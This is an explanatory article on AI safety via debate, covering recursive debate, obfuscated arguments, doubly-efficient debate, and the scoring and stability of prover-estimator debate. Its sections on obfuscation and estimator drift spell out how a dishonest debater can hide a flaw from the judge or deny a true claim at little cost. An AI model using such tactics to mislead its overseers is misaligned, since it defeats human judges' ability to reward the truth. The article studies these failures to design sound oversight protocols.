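# Stable decompositions and growing rewards in recursive AI debate

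## Recursive debate and the problem of obfuscated arguments

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems argue about an answer before a judge, who is human in the basic version, and the judge's verdict determines the reward used to train both systems. In recursive debate, one system breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the debate moves to one of them. This repeats until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to settle directly. If this works, a person can reward the truthful side without being able to check the original answer.

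Whether recursive debate works depends heavily on its rules, and much of the theoretical work aims to find rules that guarantee a truthful debater a reward. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under its rules, a truthful debater earns at least a known minimum, provided that the argument survives small errors in its parts and the rewards grow from round to round. These rules were designed to address the obfuscated arguments problem, a failure that researchers encountered when they had people play the debaters.

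### Two AIs and a judge

Developers shape AI systems largely by rewarding good outputs, so someone has to judge which outputs are good. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) begins with tasks that a person can demonstrate, such as labelling an image. For other tasks, such as making a robot do a backflip, a person cannot demonstrate a good result but can recognise one. The paper proposes debate for harder cases, where an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to notice unaided.

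Such answers are now routine. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that a single attempt at a task by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Nobody can grade attempts that long as fast as training requires.

In the 2018 game, both AIs see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then picks the side that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In most later work, one AI, Alice, answers the question and the other, Bob, disputes her answer. Training repeats the game over many questions, adjusting Alice to earn more points and Bob to take more points away from her. After training, the developer can use Alice's opening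 answer on its own, since the argument that follows it exists only to produce an accurate reward.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the game with code review. Alice submits a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes to a large program, and Bob reviews it. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. Alice traces the function on that input and maintains that the value is right. Bob disputes one step of the trace, a call to a software library, claiming that the library does not behave as Alice assumes. Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the version running in production differs from the one in the documentation. A human can settle that by looking up a version number, without having read the pull request. If Bob is right, he gains reward and Alice loses it. Over many such debates, Alice should learn to write code in which Bob can find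 no errors.

That last step assumes that a reviewer can find the mistake when there is one. Irving and colleagues said explicitly that their proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treated whether this is true in any particular setting as an empirical question.

A *decomposition* splits a claim into subclaims and gives a rule for computing the claim's truth from theirs. The *width*, q, is the number of subclaims at each split, and the *depth*, d, is the number of levels of splitting, so a full decomposition ends in as many as q^d smallest claims. For example, the claim that a computer carried out a million steps correctly splits into one claim about the first half of the steps and one about the second half, and it is true when both of those are true. The width is 2, and after 20 levels each claim concerns a single step. The *judge*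 answers one of these smallest claims. In the proofs, the judge is an "oracle", which returns a yes or a no to any small enough question without showing how it reached the answer.

Any set of debate rules should provide two guarantees. *Completeness* means that a truthful debater with a suitable argument earns at least a known reward, whatever the opponent does. *Soundness* means that some opponent can limit the average reward of a debater who answers wrongly. To be practical, that opponent must need only a limited amount of computation. Either guarantee is easy to achieve without the other. For example, a judge who rejects everything Alice proposes ensures soundness but not completeness, because the judge also rejects her truthful answers.

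### What debate can decide, and who does the work

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with a result from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. They replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm, whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question, and gave the debaters unlimited computing power.

A judge of this sort working alone can solve the problems in the class P. If one AI supplies a solution and the judge only has to check it, the judge can also handle NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to verify. If Bob can then reply, the verdict settles statements of the form "there is a move for Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, the judge sides with Alice". Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question,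 debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include perfect play in Go with a limit on turns, and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps if its state stays small.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a claim it couldn't check directly. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2^100 and how many are in the lower half of that range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it again, and after about 100 rounds the dispute is over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, gives a toy version with people as debaters. The liar claims there are nine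 primes up to 20, when there are eight. When challenged, the liar claims five up to 10, when there are four, and then two between 5 and 10, where the judge finds that 7 is the only prime.

In the toy version, Bob knows which half to attack because anyone can count the primes up to 20. For the primes below 2^100, Bob has to know the true counts to see which half is false, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2^50 steps, or about a thousand trillion. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that the complexity results are analogies and that they did not expect trained systems to cover all of PSPACE.

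Later work has made it clearer that the burden falls on the debaters. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the number of bits a judge has to read, from the question and the debate together, to decide correctly. In the basic method, Alice writes down the value at every gate of a circuit that computes the answer, where a gate is one elementary logical operation. Bob writes down the address of one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads only the address, that gate's value and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion gates.

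By applying the same trick to the judge's own procedure, they proved that the problems a judge can decide by reading on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some fixed extra information allowed for each input length. They also showed that no judge can do much better if the answer depends on every bit of the input. They estimated that for an input of a million bits, the judge would read around 20 bits. That is a little optimistic, because the constant factor depends on the problem. If the judge's procedure takes a circuit of n³ gates, their formula gives about 63 bits, which is still very little for a human to read.

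So the judge's reading time does not limit debate, at least in theory. The result again assumes debaters with unlimited computational power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether such short readings suffice when that power is limited. Real AI systems do have limits, which may leave a debater unable to find the gate to point at.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of the AIs. Two debaters who understood a problem well argued before a judge who did not. One debater was truthful throughout, and the other defended a clearly worse answer. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky puzzles. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts in a glass of water, and the reader has to work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same.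 The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They set this high target because they wanted honesty to have a systematic advantage, which a small average improvement over a baseline would not have shown.

In free-form debates, even bright, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably pick the right side, because the dishonest debater dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak points. The team therefore made the debates recursive. In each round, the debaters made a few short claims and objected to each other's, and one disputed claim became the subject of the next round. The outcome of the last round decided the whole debate.

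This exposed a different weakness, which was that debaters couldn't define terms precisely in 250 characters. A dishonest debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when defending one claim and the ice plus its trapped air when defending another. Cross-examination addressed this by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know which claim has since been attacked. An AI is easy to copy, but the human debaters had to use substitutes, such as going back and replaying the debate when an answer had changed.

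*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) named a failure that remained after all the repairs, the obfuscated argument. In such an argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the false steps are. The argument fails because of a small number of these steps, and it is too large for anyone to find them by browsing. The truthful debater can only report that some step is false and that each particular step is probably fine.

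Such arguments turned out to be easy to make. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the debater starts with whatever answer it has to defend and looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should lend real support to the answer if the judge accepts it, and should sound like something an honest debater would bring up. The debater asserts the subclaim and that it implies the answer, then repeats the procedure on both assertions.

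A simple version of the problem arises in formal logic. Suppose Alice must defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that, as far as anyone can tell, is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the conditional is false because F is false. If A is false, the conditional is true, since logic counts any conditional with a false premise as true, so the false assertion is A. Alice then splits each assertion in the same way, using new statements that are as likely to be true as false. This gives four assertions, one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After 20 rounds, there are about a million assertions, only one of them false. Although Alice constructed the argument, she knows no better than Bob which one it is.

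The physics arguments were messier but worked the same way. Barnes and Christiano drew out dishonest argument trees for puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and could see no easy way to find the error without checking every node. At the early branches, it was unclear even which half of the tree contained the error. They also drew trees for honest arguments to see whether these looked different. An honest tree had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Honest arguments can also be long chains in which a single error might spoil the result.

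The strength of the evidence from these trials is debatable. It consists of worked examples on a few physics questions, produced by people who were looking for ways to break the game, and includes no win rates. Other experts had not systematically tried to find the hidden flaws. The benefit of obfuscation was harder to see in free-form debates, where a liar has many easier tricks. Still, as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a single strategy worked on every physics question they were studying, which suggests that obfuscation is a general method that training might well discover.

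### The primality example

The standard illustration comes from number theory, where people can say exactly what the debaters can compute. Let x be the product of two large secret primes, as in RSA encryption. The question is whether x is prime, and the true answer is no.

Bob can establish this quickly. The Miller–Rabin test detects composite numbers without factoring them, by checking arithmetic rules that every prime obeys. For example, a simpler related test uses the fact that if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, which shows that 91 is composite without finding its factors, 7 and 13. Miller–Rabin uses a stronger check of this kind, which a composite number is very unlikely to pass repeatedly, and it stays fast for numbers with hundreds of digits. However, no known algorithm factors large numbers in polynomial time, and RSA depends on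 that.

Alice now lies and claims that x is prime. Following the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, the debate goes like this.

1. Alice divides the possible factors of x into q intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor.
2. Bob runs Miller–Rabin, learns that x has a factor, and concludes that at least one of Alice's claims is false. Alice can run the test too and knows the same.
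3. The rules require Bob to choose one interval to dispute. Choosing correctly means knowing roughly where a factor lies, and Bob does not know.
4. Bob chooses anyway. Alice divides the chosen interval into q smaller ones and claims that none of these contains a factor either.
5. The process repeats until an interval holds a single number. The judge divides x by that number and, almost always, finds a remainder. Alice wins.

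If x were 91, Bob could expose the lie at once. The search only has to go up to the square root, so Alice might claim that there is no factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9, and Bob would point to the second claim because 7 divides 91. If x has 2,048 binary digits, there are around 2^1024 candidates, and pointing to the half that contains a factor in every round would amount to factoring x.

A wrong choice in any round is final, because every claim underneath a true claim can be true as well. If each false claim has one false subclaim among its q subclaims and Bob picks at random, he stays on the right path with probability 1/q in each round and reaches the flaw after d rounds with probability 1/q^d. If Alice splits every claim into 10 subclaims and the debate lasts 6 rounds, Bob finds the flaw in one debate in a million on average. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, Alice's average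 reward for the false answer is 0.999998. Repetition hardly helps, because Bob would need nearly 700,000 independent attempts to have an even chance of finding the flaw at least once. The judge might as well check all million of the smallest claims instead of running that many debates.

Changing who bears the burden of proof does not fix the game either. If the judge rules that Alice loses whenever Bob insists there is a flaw somewhere, a dishonest Bob can win against any argument, including a correct one. Barnes and Christiano show this using the same numbers with the roles reversed. The honest debater argues that x is composite and supplies a long proof that the primality test is reliable, and the dishonest debater answers that some step of the proof is wrong, though it is hard to tell which. The two debates look nearly identical, because every step that anyone checks is correct in one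 and almost every step is correct in the other.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate in practice. A judge could probably learn that proving a test correct is much easier than factoring. The judge could then treat an opponent's failure to locate an error as good evidence for the proof but poor evidence for the list of intervals. The physics trees worried Barnes and Christiano more, because they had no comparable reason to give the judge. An expert who has worked on similar problems for years may find an argument's approach suspicious but be unable to explain that suspicion in steps a layperson can follow.

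Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could do much less than people had hoped in 2018. Judges can trust a large argument if it is still small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. Otherwise, if the debaters have bounded computing power, the judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could have written out and had checked in full. This shrinks the class of problems debate can handle from PSPACE to MA, the problems whose written solutions a fast checker with access to random numbers can verify. Barnes and Christiano believed that for many important decisions, honest arguments cannot be made robust enough to avoid this limit.

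### Writing the whole argument out

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) built a protocol that works within that limit. It is called "doubly-efficient" because both the judge and the truthful debater are meant to need little computation. Their motivating example is an AI that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, but no developer can pay lawyers to read a whole contract for every training example.

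The protocol has no recursion. Alice writes out every step of the reasoning in a form that a human could judge. Bob names one step as wrong. The judge looks at that step and whatever it depends on, then declares Alice the winner if the step is correct and Bob the winner otherwise.

If solving the problem takes T steps, the truthful debater needs on the order of T log T steps to win, only slightly more than solving it takes. The number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. The guarantee holds even against a liar with unlimited computing power, whereas Irving and colleagues could guarantee this only if the truthful debater had unlimited power too.

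Obfuscation fails here because the transcript contains every step of the argument, and each step is small enough for a human to judge. Debaters are assumed to be able to predict human judgements, so Bob can read through the transcript until he finds a false step. To tell the primality lie under this protocol, Alice could not just state that "there is no factor in this interval", because a human cannot judge that step. She would have to replace it with one division for every candidate in the interval, and for a 2,048-bit number that transcript would be far too long for any computer to write. Bob's argument, a few runs of Miller–Rabin, is short enough to write out in full.

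The 2024 paper also covers cases where human judges disagree with one another. Alice then states, for each judgement, the probability that a randomly chosen person would agree, and if Bob objects to one of these probabilities, the judge's side polls people to check it. Tiny errors at each of T steps might add up to a large one, so the theorem requires that when the probabilities of individual judgements shift slightly, the probability of the final outcome shifts by at most K times as much. Averaging a population's answers to a question easily meets this condition, but asking whether the number of people who said yes is odd does not, because one mistaken answer reverses the result. The number of human judgements grows with the square of K, so the protocol saves effort only when the argument is fairly robust.

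The drawback is a much longer transcript. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' later paper, the coding AI in the code-review case would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The debate would lose the back-and-forth in which Bob zooms in on one library call and Alice explains only that call.

That might be tolerable if AI systems reasoned in steps that people can follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the same work, explains why it may not be tolerable. A model can learn efficient shortcuts from vast training data, and justifying a shortcut in human terms may take far more steps than using it. Suppose an AI solves a problem in a thousand steps, each of which needs a thousand human-checkable steps to justify. The full transcript then has a million steps. With recursion,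 Alice could write the thousand steps, let Bob pick one, and justify only that one, for a total of about two thousand steps. But if Alice has filled the thousand steps with claims that neither side can evaluate, Bob does not know which to pick and needs all of them expanded, which again takes a million steps.

Later, the post proposes a possible fix for recursive debate that lets Bob test whether Alice knows what she claims to know. In the primality case, Bob could multiply two primes he has chosen and give the product to a fresh copy of Alice with no memory of the debate. If that copy claims to know which intervals are free of factors, Bob can expose it by producing the factors. An Alice who cannot handle Bob's number presumably could not handle the original either. This test requires Bob to create problems with known solutions that look just like the ones in dispute, and for some problems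 nobody can do that. The post's counterexample uses a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling procedure that nobody can feasibly run backwards, to define puzzles for which it is hard to produce even one puzzle together with its solution.

A reader also objected that Alice could just answer "I don't know" to Bob's test problem. According to the reply, this would count against Alice only if the two problems could be shown to be of related difficulty, and the researchers did not know how to make that precise but had by then found a different protocol with better properties. The following year, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published prover-estimator debate, in which Bob gives a probability for each subclaim and Alice decides which to pursue, so Bob no longer has to find the false one.

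## The rules and scoring of prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Alice makes all the arguments, and Bob only states how likely her claims are to be true.

Under the July 2026 rules of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, both AIs know in advance the depth d and the rule M_D for computing a claim's truth from its subclaims. For example, M_D might count a claim as true when at least two of its three subclaims are true. They also know ρ, which limits how far small errors in the subclaims can add up to an error in the claim above them. The stakes depend on the reward ratio r = 1/ρ, and the completeness proof relies on this value. Since ρ is normally above 1, r is normally below 1.

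### The order of play

The debate opens with Alice's answer and a small reward that depends on whether Bob finds it likely.

1. Alice answers the question with yes or no.
2. Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes.
3. A trusted source of randomness draws a yes or a no, using Bob's probability. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she receives the initial reward, r^(d+1). Otherwise she receives nothing.

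On average, Alice earns r^(d+1) times the probability Bob assigned to her answer. If Bob assigns yes a probability of 0.9, Alice earns an average of 0.9 × r^(d+1) for answering yes and 0.1 × r^(d+1) for answering no.

The rounds then count down from d to 0. Every round before round 0 has the same steps.

1. Alice says whether Bob's current probability for the claim is too low, about right or too high.
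2. Alice splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint distribution over their answers, which means a probability for every possible combination of true and false.
4. The random source draws one combination from Bob's distribution.
5. M_D turns the drawn answers into a yes or no for the claim, and Alice's reward depends on how this compares with Bob's earlier probability.
6. Alice chooses one subclaim for the next round. Bob's current probability is now the marginal probability of that subclaim, its overall probability under his joint distribution.

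In round 0, Alice makes one more call of "too low", "about right" or "too high", and the judge settles the claim. In the formal version, the smallest claims are about pieces of a long proof that nobody writes out in full. A copy of Alice writes the relevant piece without seeing the debate, and the judge checks it. Alice therefore cannot tailor her evidence to the dispute, and all her answers at this level must fit a single proof.

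Bob gives a joint distribution because separate probabilities would hide how the subclaims depend on each other. Barnes and Christiano ran into this difficulty in 2020. In their logic example, exactly one of Alice's first two assertions is false, and Bob may reasonably think each is 50% likely to be true. Those estimates alone would seem to give a 25% chance that both assertions are true, which is impossible. With a joint distribution, he can put 50% on each of the two possible cases. Barnes and Christiano's remedy was to have debaters condition each answer on the earlier ones, and Bob gave his estimates in that form in the 2025 version of prover-estimator debate. A joint distribution over three subclaims covers eight combinations, and each further subclaim doubles that number, so the width has to stay small.

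A language model can supply probabilities in at least two ways, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues. A developer can ask it the same question many times and count the answers, or read off the probability it assigns to the word "yes".

### What a round pays

In every round before the last, Alice receives

r_k = r^k · A^k · (M_D − p̂_k)

and Bob receives the negative of this amount. The symbols have the following meanings.

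- k is the number of the round, and r_k is Alice's reward in it.
- r^k is the reward ratio raised to the power k, which sets the stakes. Because r is below 1 and k counts down, the stakes rise as the debate goes on.
- A^k is Alice's call: 1 for "too low", 0 for "about right" and −1 for "too high". Here the k is only a label for the round.
- M_D is the result of applying the rule to the drawn answers, 1 for yes and 0 for no.
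- p̂_k is the probability that Bob had already given the current claim before Alice split it.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and Alice says this is too low. She gains 0.4 × r^k if the drawn answers make the claim true and loses 0.6 × r^k if they make it false. If Bob's new distribution makes the claim 80% likely, her average gain is 0.2 × r^k, the gap between his two estimates multiplied by the stakes. If it also makes the claim 60% likely, her average gain is zero.

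Alice makes her call before Bob gives his new distribution, and this order is essential. Suppose Bob puts a claim at 0.5 and his distribution over the subclaims also makes it 50% likely. The draw is still 1 or 0, so it differs from his estimate by 0.5. If Alice could wait for the draw, she would call the right direction every time and gain 0.5 × r^k from Bob even though he had made no mistake. If she could wait for the distribution alone, she would gain from every small fluctuation in his estimates. Because she has to commit first, she gains on average only if she can predict which way Bob will move.

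Both numbers in the bracket come from Bob, so a middle round tests only whether his probabilities are consistent with each other. The reward can be computed without knowing whether the claim is true. If Bob gives a false claim a probability of 0.9 and then gives a distribution that also makes it 90% likely, neither side gains on average.

Outside evidence enters only in round 0, where the reward is A^0 · (O − p̂_0). O is the judge's answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the stakes are 1 because r^0 = 1. Alice's payoff for the whole debate is the initial reward plus her rewards from all the rounds. The formal rules omit the initial reward from this total, but the proofs include it. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language post about the 2025 version, counts the rounds upward and sets r above 2, which also makes later rounds worth more.

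Earlier debate rules could reward a debater for overstating probabilities. If a claim is 98% likely to be true and the judge picks whoever gave the better answer, then 98% of the time a liar who states 99.99% beats an honest debater who states 98%. Barnes and Christiano therefore switched to a proper scoring rule, which scores forecasts so that a debater does best on average by stating its real belief. In prover-estimator debate, Alice's calls have a similar effect. Suppose the last claim is 98% likely as far as either AI can tell. If Bob states 99.99% and Alice calls this too high, she loses 0.0001 in 98% of debates but gains 0.9999 in the other 2%, for an average gain of about 0.02. If he states 98%, no call gains her anything on average.

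In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two small language models to play this game but scored Bob with the Brier score, which penalises him by the squared gap between each of his probabilities and the truth. This is simple to train on, but it needs a correct answer for every subclaim, and they took those answers from larger models. The original formula needs only one answer from the judge per debate, which matters a great deal if the judge is a person.

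### A debate in which both sides are honest

Suppose Alice has changed a program and claims that the new version is faster than the old one. By agreement, the claim counts as true if the new version is faster on at least two of three benchmarks (standard speed tests), and it counts as faster on a benchmark if it was faster in at least two of three runs. The judge can settle a single run by comparing two times in a log. The depth is 2, the width is 3, and there are nine runs in all. The new version was faster in all nine, and Alice knows this. Bob is also honest, but he is less sure of the results.

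For a two-out-of-three rule, ρ is 2. The result is most sensitive to errors when exactly two subclaims are true, because an error in either one reverses it. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the parent claim is wrong with probability at most 2ε. The reward ratio is therefore 1/2, the initial reward is 1/8, and the stakes are 1/4 in round 2, 1/2 in round 1 and 1 in round 0.

Alice answers yes. Bob puts yes at 0.9, the draw comes out as yes, and Alice receives 0.125.

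In round 2, Alice says 0.9 is too low because the claim is true, and offers the three benchmarks as subclaims. Bob gives a 70% chance that the new version is faster on all three and a 10% chance that it is faster on none. He gives a 5% chance that it fails only on the first, 5% that it fails only on the second and 10% that it fails only on the third. The chance of at least two successes is therefore 90%, which agrees with his earlier estimate. In the draw, the new version fails only on the third benchmark, so the rule returns yes and Alice gains 1/4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.025.

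Bob's marginal probabilities for the three benchmarks are 0.85, 0.85 and 0.80. All three subclaims are true, so Bob's estimate for the third is the furthest off, and Alice chooses that one. It doesn't matter that the draw had the third benchmark failing, because only Bob's probability of 0.80 carries over to round 1.

Alice calls 0.80 too low and offers the three runs. Bob gives 60% to success in all three, 20% to success in none, 5% each to failure in only the first or only the second, and 10% to failure in only the third. The probability of at least two successes is therefore 80%, which again matches his earlier estimate. All three runs succeed in the draw, so Alice gains 1/2 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.1. The marginal probabilities of success are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.70, so she chooses the third run and calls 0.70 too low. The judge reads the log and answers yes, and Alice gains 0.3.

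| Stage | Bob's probability | Result | Alice's reward | Average over all draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0.90 | yes (draw) | 0.125 | 0.1125 |
| Round 2 | 0.90 | yes (draw) | 0.025 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 0.80 | yes (draw) | 0.100 | 0 |
| Round 0 | 0.70 | yes (judge) | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Total | | | 0.550 | 0.4125 |

Alice was a little lucky, because every draw favored her. If every draw had gone against her, which happens in one debate in 500, she would have ended with −0.325 despite being right about everything. The guarantees therefore concern average rewards. Her average reward in the middle rounds is zero because Bob's estimates are consistent with each other, and she gains from his doubts only when the judge answers.

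If Bob had been certain of every true claim, Alice would have received 0.125 at the opening and nothing afterwards. That total is r^(d+1), the minimum that the theorem guarantees to a truthful Alice with a suitable argument. Bob's doubts reduced his loss at the opening by 0.0125 on average but increased his loss at the end by 0.3.

### What Alice has to know

In that debate, Alice uses the strategy from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' completeness proof. She calls Bob's probability too low if the claim is true and too high if it is false, then moves to the subclaim whose marginal probability is furthest from the truth. She never needs to say "about right", because if Bob gives a true claim a probability of 1 and keeps it there, "too low" earns a reward of zero.

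To play this way, Alice needs the right answer to every claim she might face. *Provability* is the condition that one strategy available to her can correctly answer the original question and every subclaim in its own decomposition, down to the smallest. The theorem still holds if this condition fails on a small share of questions. Alice needs to write out only part of the decomposition. With 10 subclaims per claim and 6 levels, she compares Bob's estimates with the truth for 60 of more than a million subclaims. But she must be able to answer any of them, because Bob's estimates influence which ones she reaches.

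Provability depends on the argument as well as the answer. Suppose x is the product of two large secret primes and Alice correctly says that it is not prime. If she divides the possible factors into intervals, she cannot say which interval contains a factor, so this argument is not provable, even though her answer was easy to find. She can argue from the steps of the Miller–Rabin test instead. If x is prime, the interval argument becomes provable, because Alice knows from testing x, without searching the intervals, that none of them contains a factor. The argument still has a different weakness, because a single factor in any interval would reverse the conclusion.

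Without this condition, it would be too easy to make an argument look robust. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving points out that one could rewrite a problem in an algebraic form with so much redundancy that there would always seem to be plenty of independent evidence. This rewriting doesn't help Alice if she cannot answer the rewritten claims.

### Why Bob no longer has to find the flaw

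Designers of recursive debate had already tried several ways of choosing the next claim. The 2019 rules of Barnes and colleagues did not specify which disputed objection to pursue, so the team pessimistically let the dishonest debater choose. Barnes and Christiano also considered choosing at random between the two debaters' proposals. But a dishonest debater could then stall by returning to the same question whenever its proposal was selected, so they made debaters give up a little of their score for the right to choose. In the primality example, Bob chose the next claim.

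Under all of these rules, the honest debater might need to know where the liar's mistake is. Prover-estimator debate moves this burden to Alice, who has to find a mistake in Bob's probabilities and say whether it makes them too high or too low. If neither AI can locate the flaw in Alice's argument, Bob benefits.

The primality lie shows the effect. Alice claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten intervals, and claims that each interval contains no factor. In fact x has a single factor in that range, and as far as either AI can tell, each interval is equally likely to contain it. Bob has run the Miller–Rabin test, so he gives "x is prime" a probability of 0, and Alice's initial reward is zero. In his joint distribution for the ten subclaims, exactly one is false, with a 10% chance for each. The probability that all ten are true is therefore 0, which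 matches his opening estimate, and each subclaim has a marginal probability of 0.9.

Alice now picks an interval and can call 0.9 too low or too high. To gain on average from either call, she would need to know something about where the factor is. When she splits the interval into ten, Bob spreads the remaining 10% chance of a factor evenly over the smaller intervals, so his estimate for each is 0.99. After six splits, his estimate is 0.999999. If Alice calls that too low, she gains a millionth of a point almost every time and loses nearly a whole point one time in a million, so her average gain is zero. Under the old rules, the same lie won her almost every debate. An RSA number of 2,048 bits would need over 300 splits, but her average gain would still be zero.

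Bob didn't need to know more about the factors than Alice did. He only had to express his ignorance accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review. Finding a bug by reading is difficult, but a reviewer can often estimate from the code's structure where bugs are likely. The reviewer can then ask for tests, and the author has to provide enough that the code is still probably correct even if any one test is unconvincing.

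The new rules make Alice's job harder when she is telling the truth, because Bob can attack a sound argument by giving low probabilities to many of its parts. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later gave the choice of subclaim back to Bob, who draws one at random with weights computed from how the conclusion depends on each subclaim. He therefore still does not have to find the flaw. Under this protocol, Alice loses immediately if her conclusion is too sensitive to its parts.

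### Why the prover leads and the estimator follows

The theory treats the debate as a game in which Alice, the leader, commits to a strategy, and Bob, the follower, sees it before choosing his own. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a *Stackelberg equilibrium* as one in which the follower's strategy is the best reply to the leader's, and the leader has chosen with that reply in mind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice answers nearly all questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium of this kind, provided that suitable arguments exist.

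Alice can go first when she is truthful because her honest strategy does not depend on who Bob is. Giving the right answers earns her the minimum on average against any Bob, even one with unlimited computing power. When Alice lies, her strategy must be fixed before the proof can construct a Bob who beats her, because the construction repeatedly plays that strategy against itself. This method keeps the computation Bob needs not too far above hers.

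Other games between AIs reverse this order. In prover-verifier games, a prover writes solutions and a verifier scores them, and the prover may try to get a wrong solution accepted. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that its version of the game has completeness and soundness exactly when the verifier leads. That verifier is a scoring rule that must hold up against whatever provers try afterwards, whereas Bob has his own score to protect and can adapt to the particular Alice he faces.

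Li and colleagues consider it a weakness that Bob's winning strategy can depend on Alice's in complicated ways. In their own protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does. They expect training towards dominant strategies to be much more stable in practice.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that Alice trains against a Bob who has already adapted to her. Guan and Hou did this in their experiment, updating Bob in every iteration and Alice in every fifth.

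## Estimator drift and the stability of a decomposition

Asking Bob only for probabilities protects him when neither AI can find the flaw in Alice's argument, but it also helps him when he is dishonest and the argument is sound. If a claim needs many subclaims to be true, Bob can deny the claim while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim. *Estimator drift* is moving between true and false estimates through such small errors. Bob can drift from a false estimate to nearly true ones, so that he loses almost no reward when the judge answers. He can also drift from a true estimate to false ones, so that Alice loses reward for being right.

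### Two debates over a true claim

Suppose Alice correctly claims that a program passed all 1,000 of its tests. The program has ten packages, each package has ten modules, and each module has ten tests. At every level, a claim is true only if all ten of its subclaims are true. The width is 10 and the depth is 3, and the judge can settle the last claim by looking up one test result.

Alice plays the honest strategy from the completeness proof. Every claim is true, so she says that each of Bob's estimates is too low, and she always moves to the subclaim where his estimate is furthest from the truth. To see what goes wrong, suppose every round counts equally (r = 1), which the actual rules do not allow for an argument like this one. An honest Bob would then state a probability of 1 throughout, and Alice would receive 1 point at the opening and nothing afterwards.

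A dishonest Bob can open with an estimate of 0 instead, which leaves Alice with no initial reward. In round 3, he says that exactly one of the ten packages failed, and that each is equally likely to be the one. If that were so, the program could not have passed all its tests, so his new distribution agrees with his opening estimate and Alice's call of "too low" earns nothing. Yet each package now has a 0.9 marginal probability of having passed, only 0.1 away from the truth.

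Alice picks a package. Bob now says there is a 10% chance that exactly one of its modules failed and a 90% chance that none did. This is consistent with his 0.9 and gives each module a probability of 0.99. He does the same with the tests in the module she picks, and each gets 0.999. The judge finds that the chosen test passed, and Alice gains 0.001.

Bob's errors in this debate are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Each split divides his error by ten, and he loses no points on average from any consistency check. Alice ends with a thousandth of a point for a true answer that should have earned her a full point. Her choice of package, module and test makes no difference, because Bob treats all ten alternatives alike each time. With six levels instead of three, she would end with a millionth of a point.

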